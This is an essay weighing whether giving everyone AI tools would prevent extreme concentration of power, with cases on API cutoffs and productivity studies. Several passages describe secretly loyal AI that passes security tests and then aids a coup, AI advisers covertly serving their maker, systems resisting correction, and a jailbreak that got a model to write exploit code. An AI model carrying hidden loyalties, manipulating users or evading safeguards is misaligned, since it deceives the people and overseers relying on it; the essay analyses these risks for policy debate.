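# Would giving everyone AI tools prevent the concentration of power?

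## The objection from concentrated power and the reply from wide distribution

Artificial intelligence (AI) can augment people or act autonomously. Augmentation increases what people can do while they still set the goals and make the decisions. Autonomous AI carries out whole tasks, or runs whole functions, without a person deciding the steps. A tax office augments its inspectors when it gives them a program for spotting odd returns. If software chooses the returns, questions the taxpayers and sets the penalties, the office is using autonomous AI. Many people who worry about where AI is heading prefer augmentation, since inspectors who still make the decisions can catch a mistake or refuse a bad order. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) take this position on behalf of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and that Altman runs. They write that automating everything would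 be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should go on deciding what is worth doing.

The power concentration objection holds that augmented humans are no safer than autonomous AI, because keeping humans in charge does not settle which humans will be in charge, and a few could come to dominate everyone else. Defenders of augmentation usually answer with the diffusion reply, which holds that if everyone has a capable AI assistant, augmented humans will keep one another in balance and nobody will be able to dominate the rest. OpenAI's founders gave a version of this reply in 2015, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed another in the summer of 2026.

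### Power and its concentration

Power, in this debate, is the ability to get one's way against the opposition of others. Stead and Hobbs use a nearly identical definition, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Because power depends on what opponents can do, everyone can become more capable without any shift in power, and the people whose capability rises least can even lose power. For example, a tenant with a free AI lawyer can do more than she could last year, but whether she has more power over her landlord depends on what the landlord's lawyers can now do too.

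Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must let one actor or a small group acquire power, those actors must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows very rich on AI falls well short of this definition if courts, rivals and voters can still check it. A junta that seizes a country with drones and collapses a year later also falls well short, because its rule never became entrenched.

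Power is unequally distributed today, but the world is still some way from the extreme case. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men have a combined wealth of around $1 trillion. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

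### What the objection claims

Even dictators depend on other people, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An army needs personnel, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs a broad workforce. Soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of them on side. Stead and Hobbs add to these the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could challenge a head of state, and the boards and executives who could challenge the head of a company.

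Every large undertaking has needed this kind of cooperation. 80,000 Hours counts 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million who keep Amazon running, and somebody had to convince them all that the work was good, or at least tolerable. An AI workforce would not have to be convinced. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, that reason would disappear, whatever rights the constitution guaranteed.

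Much writing about AI risk concerns systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Engineers might eventually solve that problem, but the objection from concentrated power would remain, because it doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. The objection might even get stronger, because perfectly obedient AI would remove a deterrent. Among the reasons power could stay distributed, 80,000 Hours lists the fear that an unreliable AI would turn on the person who tried to seize power with it.

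To a president who replaces a ministry with software, the change can look like augmentation, because the president still sets the goals, makes the decisions, and can do far more than before. To the officials who used to work there, the ministry now runs on autonomous AI. A rule that required only a human in charge would allow this, so the objection is a problem for people who favour augmentation as well as for those who favour automation.

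Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group, or a single person, could use such a workforce to seize power. In one, which they call singular loyalty, the AI systems that replace human staff are loyal to one leader. They worry most about armies, where a head of state could push for drones and robots that put his commands first despite nominal legal limits, and where competing countries could deploy the systems before anyone had built proper safeguards. A leader with loyal systems only in the civil administration could still use them for surveillance, censorship, propaganda and targeting opponents, and work towards a coup from inside the government. After a successful coup, strikes would lose their force because AI workers could replace the strikers, and the leader could replace his own supporters too.

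A secretly loyal AI system is built to appear to serve the law and the public while covertly serving a small group. Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger inside AI companies, where a chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. That generation could then shape its successors. Their example is a military robot that passes its security tests and takes part in a coup after delivery.

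80,000 Hours describes a milder case in a fictional story set in the early 2030s. A firm named Apex AI supplies the systems that advise a powerful government council, and those systems further Apex's interests in ways that weaker models cannot detect. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival. Everyone in the story has a personal AI adviser, but most of these advisers are cut-down versions of the two companies' own models. When citizens ask about the merger, the advisers argue persuasively that it serves the national interest.

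The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives use AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or cyberattacks that nobody else can match, and strengthen their position until they can stage a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already run some models internally without releasing them to the public. The gap between internal and public models could widen quickly if AI systems began to do the research that produces better AI systems.

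The objection is an argument about mechanisms, and it concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. No AI-enabled coup has happened. Davidson and colleagues think one could occur even in an established democracy, while 80,000 Hours grants that its military scenarios may sound far-fetched and that mature democracies almost never suffer coups of any sort. But a plotter may not need to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the forces to stay in barracks. The best-supported part of the objection is the historical claim that rulers have needed people, but how far AI will remove that need is still an open question.

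The objectors also favor some distribution. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent providers. They also call for rules against misuse and audits for hidden loyalties. So they disagree with the reply from wide distribution partly over who should receive what, and whether distribution alone can prevent the concentration of power.

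### How the reply took shape

OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015. Its founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The second phrase originally ended "as is possible safely", as quoted the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but OpenAI's page today omits the word "safely".

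In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Elon Musk, who co-chaired the laboratory with Altman, said he preferred many AIs to few. He hoped each person would come to treat AI as part of themselves, much as people already treat their email and phone apps, with no large central intelligence separate from everyone. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a Musk biography that says the founders had debated over dinner whether a few systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many because they thought competing systems would check and balance each other.

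Levy asked whether wide distribution would also arm Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the serious danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went out of control or fell into the wrong hands.

The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted that exchange six days after the announcement, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), to attack it. He imagined a group of elites in 1920 who feared that one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb. They found a design that needed no uranium and that anyone could build from the parts of a Model T car, and they posted the instructions to every household. This prevented a monopoly, but the bomb tended to destroy a hemisphere if its builder made a mistake.

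In the parable, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral are racing to build AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he tests his system for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral has the advantage if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Alexander hoped that the ablest researchers would put Dr. Good ahead by joining him. But if Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing, and everyone else then has to move as fast as the least careful developer to keep up.

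Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many people would hold roughly equal systems and nobody could exploit a monopoly. He doubted both conditions. AI might go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, which he and others call a hard takeoff, leaving no time for a balance of power to form. A powerful system might also resist correction, in which case it would hardly matter who had it.

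Alexander's essay only partly supports the objection from concentrated power, though. He ranked domination by a company far below extinction as a danger, and he expected a government to step in against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as it was. He was arguing more about which danger should come first than about whether wide distribution keeps people in balance with each other.

OpenAI soon changed what it intended to distribute. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory came closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was fine "to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during a legal fight with Musk, so it had a reason to choose these lines, but they do show how early its idea of distribution changed. By 2024, OpenAI was pointing to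 a free service that hundreds of millions of people used each day, and saying that it empowered every individual who used it.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that licensing the development of the most capable models would create the concentration of power that people feared, and that offering the public AI as a service was not enough to prevent it. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, he argued, just as no manufacturer can guarantee it of a pen. Regulators who insist on safety must therefore limit the public to a narrow interface, such as a chat window, while people inside a few companies keep the full model. Those insiders can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead keeps growing. Anyone else who wants power must then steal a copy, take a job close to one, or train a rival,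 which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million.

Howard would give everyone the full model. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education or a vote, and he wanted to ask the same about AI. He expected most people to use it to create and to protect. As support, he cited open-source software and cyber security, where many people looking for faults have found many of them. These analogies are reasonable, but they show that openness can improve shared software, not that it keeps people equal in power.

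OpenAI returned to the theme in 2026 and kept the service model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He prefers the second and proposes to reach it by putting general AI into as many hands as possible. He adds that laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone, and that society will need defences, including countermeasures that work against any pathogen and rapid repair of open-source software. He also reserves the right to trade some empowerment for resilience in future. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the pledge to resist the consolidation of power. Five days later, Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people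 can do).

The Decoder noted that Altman's principles offer users access but never mention a variety of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still describe itself as decentralising power. Howard's 2023 complaint applies here almost word for word.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed letter dated 24 July, argues that such models let organisations keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on a single supplier, while competition spreads the gains. The letter concedes that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable strength.

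The open-weights letter is a lobbying document. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft shepherded it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model (a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time). Four days before the letter's release, news broke that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. OpenAI and Google joined after the first release, OpenAI by 2 August, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

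Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that a person who downloads a model gets a corporate product but no say over the data centres, chips and private records that make it useful at scale. The leading suppliers of those chips and cloud services signed the letter. The letter's wording gives the objection some support, since the "control" it promises goes mainly to customers and organisations.

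Alexander has softened his position, and calls himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after the letter. When he objected a decade earlier, he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. He now says that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as such a laboratory would. He still fears hackers and bioterrorists and expects open weights to prove unsustainable. But he thinks open weights could determine whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and he would let their defenders try.

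### The reply as seven premises

From 2015 to 2026, defenders of wide distribution kept much the same conclusion but changed what they proposed to distribute, from research to a full model, a service or a set of weights. They seldom explain how distributing any of these would lead to a balance of power. Their argument needs seven premises, and if all seven hold, augmentation with wide distribution answers the objection. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, so the following sections test each one separately.

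1. Wide use brings wide control. Access means being able to use an AI system on terms that someone else sets. Control means being able to decide what the system does, to change it, and to keep using it when others object. OpenAI's promise of a personal AGI moves from access to dispersed power in one step. Howard denies that a hosted service allows the step, and the companies behind the Microsoft letter believe that open weights supply what is missing.

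2. The same tools give people similar power. Two people with one model may differ in money, data, staff and skill. The reply needs the model to narrow such differences, or at least not to multiply them, because power depends on what one's opponents can do.

3. Similar capability gives a lasting balance. OpenAI's founders expected competing systems to hold each other in check. For that to last, a small lead must not decide a contest outright, and must not grow into a large one.

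4. Defence can hold. Wide distribution arms attackers along with everyone else, so the reply needs defenders with comparable tools to keep up at a cost they can bear. Altman's call for pathogen countermeasures and safer software rests on this, as does defensive accelerationism, Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that protect people without central authority.

5. The dispersed many can act together. When Altman told Levy that humanity's collective force contains its bad members, he assumed that the members could find each other and agree in time. AI might help by making it easier to gather people's preferences. It might also hinder them, as 80,000 Hours warns, if the powerful use it to bias advice or manipulate the people who would resist.

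6. Nobody holds a far stronger model. Altman's worst case in 2015 was one AI that nothing could counteract. Tools in every hand offer little comfort if a company or a government keeps something much better for itself, and exclusive access is the route to a coup that depends on exactly that.

7. Everyone keeps people in the work, or the balance survives if someone does not. A company or state that replaces its staff with autonomous AI may outpace rivals who still rely on augmented people, and it loses the employees who could have refused an order. The pressure to do so already reaches the advocates of augmentation: Altman and Pachocki reject full automation in the same plan whose first listed goal is an automated AI researcher, though one that they want to stay steerable and connected to people.

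## Using an AI system and controlling it

The diffusion reply rests on the premise that wide use of AI brings wide control over it. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI systems, but nearly all of them use one that someone else controls. The difference between using a system and controlling it hardly matters until someone with influence over the system wants a user to stop, and a balance of power has to survive that situation.

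### Who decides what AI systems do

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people conflate several things when they say that AI is concentrated. Development is concentrated if a few organisations build the most capable models. Service provision is concentrated if a few companies run the models that everyone else uses. Control is concentrated if a few people, or a single AI agent, determine what the systems do. One kind of concentration can occur without the others. For example, one laboratory could build the best model and let hundreds of companies host it, or a few companies could host all the models while millions of customers choose the tasks.

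Barnett thinks the second arrangement is roughly what exists today. He thinks development is becoming concentrated and service provision seems to be going the same way, but users already hold much of the control. Someone who rents a model chooses its tasks, supplies its inputs and can sometimes fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). He compares this to renting a server from Amazon. Amazon has the final say over the machine in a dispute, but it lets customers run more or less what they like because it depends on their money and couldn't use all those servers itself. Contracts and laws might eventually protect AI customers as they protect people with bank accounts.

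One critic answered that control depends on the other two, because whoever owns the models and the computers can cut everybody else off, and probably would if AI began to advance very quickly. Barnett replies that a company that did this would suffer heavy losses from lost customers and broken contracts. He grants that if a company such as OpenAI could take over the systems it hosts without those losses, control was concentrated all along and people had misjudged it. He says the same about a government that could nationalise AI whenever it liked.

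Barnett was mostly worried about a different danger, that all the world's AI systems might combine into one agent with its own aims. That becomes less likely if millions of users give the systems different tasks, even if a provider could cut off any of those users at any time. But the argument that spreading AI tools prevents the concentration of power also requires that providers can't easily cut off their opponents. A provider that depends on revenue can't afford to drop all its customers, but it can usually afford to drop a particular opponent.

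### Cursor and the threat of withdrawal

Businesses mostly use frontier models through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI, offered its users models from several companies this way. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor.

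In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it was cutting off Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI set the cutoff for 12 November, the longest notice the contract provided, and said it would give Cursor no new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra.

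OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding product that competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC judged in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a "competitive instrument". Both explanations could be true, and a customer in Cursor's position cannot tell them apart.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also sets tighter limits on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, though the companies have released few details and no financial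 terms.

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If the guess about revenue is right, the case supports Barnett, because a provider cancelled a withdrawal that would have cost it money. But few customers have an owner like SpaceX to bargain for them. The contract also gave Cursor limited protection, since it allowed OpenAI to leave, apparently with less than eleven weeks' notice.

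Individual developers had a better fallback than Cursor because they could have connected the program to OpenAI through their own API accounts, at standard prices. So OpenAI was threatening an intermediary, and most of the intermediary's users would have kept some access to OpenAI's models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's customers lost access without notice. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those among Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic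 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order came from the US Commerce Department. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter notifying the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Lawyers cited in the paper regarded it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

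The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that, in its own tests of its product and other models, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model could write the same code. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that make the bypass sound more serious, in which the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working attack code.

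Customers lost Fable, the best tool they had, for 19 days, though they kept Anthropic's other models. Some businesses had built Fable into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of a task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its strongest new models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

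The revenue incentive Barnett describes could not protect these customers. Anthropic wanted to keep them and publicly disagreed with the order, but the Commerce Department had no subscription revenue at stake. A government order can therefore cut off customers overnight, even if their provider is trustworthy.

### Changes, refusals, monitoring and prices

A provider can also affect its customers without cutting them off, by changing a model while they are using it. Fable returned in July with a stricter classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The new classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers who preferred the June version could not go back to it.

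They at least knew about that change. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could worsen a model's answers without notice if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A customer can check for such changes by regularly running the same test questions, or can negotiate a contract that fixes the model version for a year or two. But the tests only catch changes that affect the answers to those questions, and once the provider retires a model, the customer has to move to another one.

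Refusals are easier to notice. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Since July, the service has notified users of each block and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users can accept the weaker answer, rephrase the question, try another company, or apply to become a trusted user, as Mythos 5's partners had to. Providers have good reasons to refuse to write attack code for strangers, but they also decide what to block, and could use the same system to block requests on other subjects.

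Screening requests also involves reading them. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards and shut down successful ones. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that a state at the hub of a network can cut off its adversaries or watch their traffic. A customer who fears being watched can remove names from its requests or negotiate a shorter retention period. It can also keep its most sensitive work off the service, but then it can't use the model for that work.

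Providers can also change the price of access. After Fable returned, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, after which they had to pay with usage credits. Ordinary competition protects customers best against price rises, because they can switch to a cheaper model or company, but it protects them less if they have spent months adapting their work to one model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading laboratories commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings, so today's prices may not last.

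### What open weights hand over

Open weights remove most of the worries about depending on a provider. People who download a model and run it on their own computers can keep the same version for as long as they like and retrain it, including to stop it refusing tasks. No provider can read their requests or take the model away by ending a contract.

People who download a model's weights don't get the data, methods and staff that produced them, so they depend on the developer to publish a better model. Several of the strongest open models come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases. Users also can't see everything the developer trained into the weights. If a developer had built in a secret loyalty, every downloaded copy would have it, and a user might retrain the model several times without discovering it.

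The largest open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, but can make the answers somewhat worse. Nvidia's H100, a chip found in many AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 70 of them to hold the uncompressed weights or 18 for the compressed ones. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

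By contrast, Willison (2026) ran an open model, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop in November. It has 27 billion parameters, which would take up about 14 gigabytes at half a byte each. Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. Publishing its weights gives control to anyone who can pay for a small cluster of data-centre chips, including many companies, universities and governments but very few individuals.

Everyone else who wants to run Kimi K3 will have to rent the machines, and ownership of those machines is also concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Even a leading laboratory may have to rent from a competitor. Clubic cites a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres.

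People who run an open-weight model on rented machines still depend on a cloud provider, but less than API customers do. If the cloud provider drops them, they can run exactly the same version of the model in any other suitable data centre, whereas API customers who lose their provider have to find a different model.

### Two ways to run an election campaign

Suppose an opposition party uses AI in a six-week election campaign. Its staff write the programme and approve every message, while the AI sorts reports from canvassers, drafts answers to voters' questions and prepares replies to the government's attacks. This is the kind of use that supporters of AI augmentation hope for, and the party accesses the AI entirely through an API.

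In the second week, the government orders the provider to suspend the model on security grounds, possibly by honest mistake. The provider complies under protest and works to have the order lifted. If that takes 19 days, as it did with Fable, the party loses almost half its campaign. Even if the party wins in court a month after the election, it can't recover the lost votes.

The government could also harm the party without suspending anything. The provider may hold a month of the party's requests, which would be a fairly complete record of its strategy, and an investigator with a legal order might obtain them. Or the provider might tighten its rules on political content because it fears the government. The party's requests for replies to attacks would then go to a weaker model, while its requests for leaflets about opening hours would be handled as before.

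If the party instead runs an open model on its own servers, the government can stop it only by banning the software or sending police to seize the machines. The Trump administration's plan to ban Chinese models shows that a government may consider outlawing even a published model. But a raid on the opposition's headquarters requires willing officers, and the public can see it. Running the model locally therefore restores some of the need for human cooperation that, according to the power concentration objection, AI would remove.

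But to run its own model, the party needs technicians and has to protect its servers from hackers, which an API provider would otherwise do. If it can't afford the hardware for a model like Kimi K3, it has to use one that fits on office computers, while the governing party may be using a frontier model. The opposition would then fully control its model, but the model might not be good enough to help it win.

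### When rivals and contracts protect customers

Defenders of the diffusion reply can say that this exaggerates what any one provider can do. Customers can switch providers, contracts bind both sides, and open models limit how badly a company can treat people before they leave.

Cursor's experience supports them. It already offered models from several companies, and SpaceX's own Grok 4.5 was available on every plan. It also had eleven weeks to prepare, so it could probably have survived the cutoff.

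Competition protected Cursor because other models were good enough for its users, it had time to move, and OpenAI's dispute with Musk's companies did not oblige any other supplier to stop serving it. Fable's customers had decent substitutes but no time to switch. American laboratories compete hard for customers but are all subject to the same government, and the pressure on Anthropic also reached its main rival. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request in the same weeks to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval rights over who may use their most advanced systems.

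In such a case, the customer may be able to switch to a foreign or open model, although the best open models are still less capable than the strongest closed ones. Switching works best if the customer has set up the replacement beforehand. A hospital that keeps a tested open model on its own servers can switch within a day, but one that starts looking for hardware after the order arrives may need months.

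Contracts help if they require long notice and courts can enforce them quickly, but a government can override them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states negotiate guarantees of access, which suggests they don't expect the market to provide them.

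Competition among AI providers best protects customers whom nobody has a reason to stop. A shop that loses its AI bookkeeper can find another the same afternoon, because several companies want its business and no government objects. Barnett is largely right that renting a model gives such customers practical control. His claim is weakest for opposition parties, investigative journalists and foreign governments in a dispute with Washington, because the authority that wants to stop them may be able to pressure several providers at once. The argument that spreading AI widely prevents the concentration of power relies on groups like these to keep the powerful in check, but they can only use AI, not control it, unless they run models on hardware they can keep.

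## Why the same tool gives people unequal power

Even if everyone controlled their AI by running the same open model on hardware they could keep, some people would get far more out of it than others. The model could narrow or widen the differences between people, depending on how it combined with what each person already had.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose one user has a skill of 1 and another has a skill of 4, measured by what each can produce alone. A tool that adds a fixed amount to each user's output, such as 5, raises them to 6 and 9. The stronger user used to produce four times as much as the weaker one and now produces only 1.5 times as much. The difference between them is still 3, but it matters less relative to the larger totals.

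Now suppose the tool is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, and that people can run several at once. Each person's output is then their skill times the number of agents they can direct effectively. The weaker user, whose skill is 1, can direct two agents, so her output doubles from 1 to 2. The stronger user, whose skill is 4, can direct 20 and produces 4 × 20 = 80. The stronger user's output is now 40 times the weaker user's, up from four times.

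Multiplication doesn't widen the gap by itself. If each of them directed ten agents, they would produce 10 and 40, and the ratio would still be 4. It rises to 40 because the stronger user also directs ten times as many agents, perhaps because he has more money to run them or is better at dividing up work and checking it. Giving everybody the same number of agents would therefore preserve the old inequality, and only a tool that adds would shrink it. (How much a given ratio matters also depends on how strongly a lead in strength becomes a lead in results.)

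### Evidence that AI levels people

Early studies of chatbots at work mostly found something like the first case. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested chat replies that workers could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more, while the best workers gained little and their conversations got slightly worse. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

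The likely explanation is that the system had learned from the company's best workers and passed their habits on. The weaker workers' messages came to read more like those of the stronger ones. The best workers had less to learn from the system because it was partly imitating them.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how ChatGPT affected professional writing in early 2023. They asked 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two short tasks, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. On the second task, this half took 40% less time, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT scored their work 18% higher. Among people without ChatGPT, scores on the two tasks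 had a correlation of 0.41. Among those with it, the correlation was only 0.14, so how well a person did on the first task predicted much less about how well they did on the second.

But the participants contributed very little to this result. A third of those with ChatGPT said they had handed in its first answer unedited, most of the others made only superficial changes, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. The tool had mostly replaced their skill, which is awkward for supporters of augmentation because it suggests that AI equalises people most when they contribute least. Noy and Zhang also point out that their tasks fitted into a short prompt and required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

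Both studies tested tools that are now several generations old, but newer work also shows the levelling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave a business problem to 1,174 adults with very different amounts of schooling. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large.

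When the participants then did an exercise without AI, the gap between the groups was still there. If a tool narrows a gap only while people are using it, anyone who can withdraw the tool can bring the gap back. The support workers kept some of their gains. When the assistant went down, they still worked faster than they had before it arrived, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely.

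A gap can also close because the best people do worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the AI disrupted the work of top performers. The AI improved conversations with customers, but their problems were not solved more often.

### Evidence that AI widens the gap

Running a business is a much less clearly defined task than answering a support chat. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. They randomly assigned half the owners to receive an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other half a standard business guide. They then surveyed the owners about revenue and profits four times over two months.

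On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median when the trial began did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median did about 15% better. If both estimates are right, the adviser increased the ratio of a strong business's performance to a weak one's by more than a quarter (1.15 divided by 0.9 is about 1.28). The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the adviser had no effect, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time for the weaker businesses and about 7% of the time for the stronger ones.

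The published version of Otis and colleagues' study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no difference in what weaker and stronger business owners asked or in the advice they got, but the two groups followed different advice. In their 2024 draft, the researchers had thought that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems, an explanation they later dropped. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, they explain that everyone received some generic suggestions and some that fitted their business. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices and pay for advertising, which reduced their margins. Among the stronger owners, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

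So the adviser made things worse for people who couldn't tell good advice from bad, which means its effect was neither a fixed gain for everyone nor a simple multiple of skill. GPT-4 in 2023 was an early tool, and a current model with access to a shop's accounts might filter out the bad suggestions itself. The researchers consider this promising but unsolved. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), a review of experiments, likewise found that the gains depend on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate what the AI produces.

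Practice may also matter. In the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation (Anthropic, 2026). The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for things like country and choice of model.

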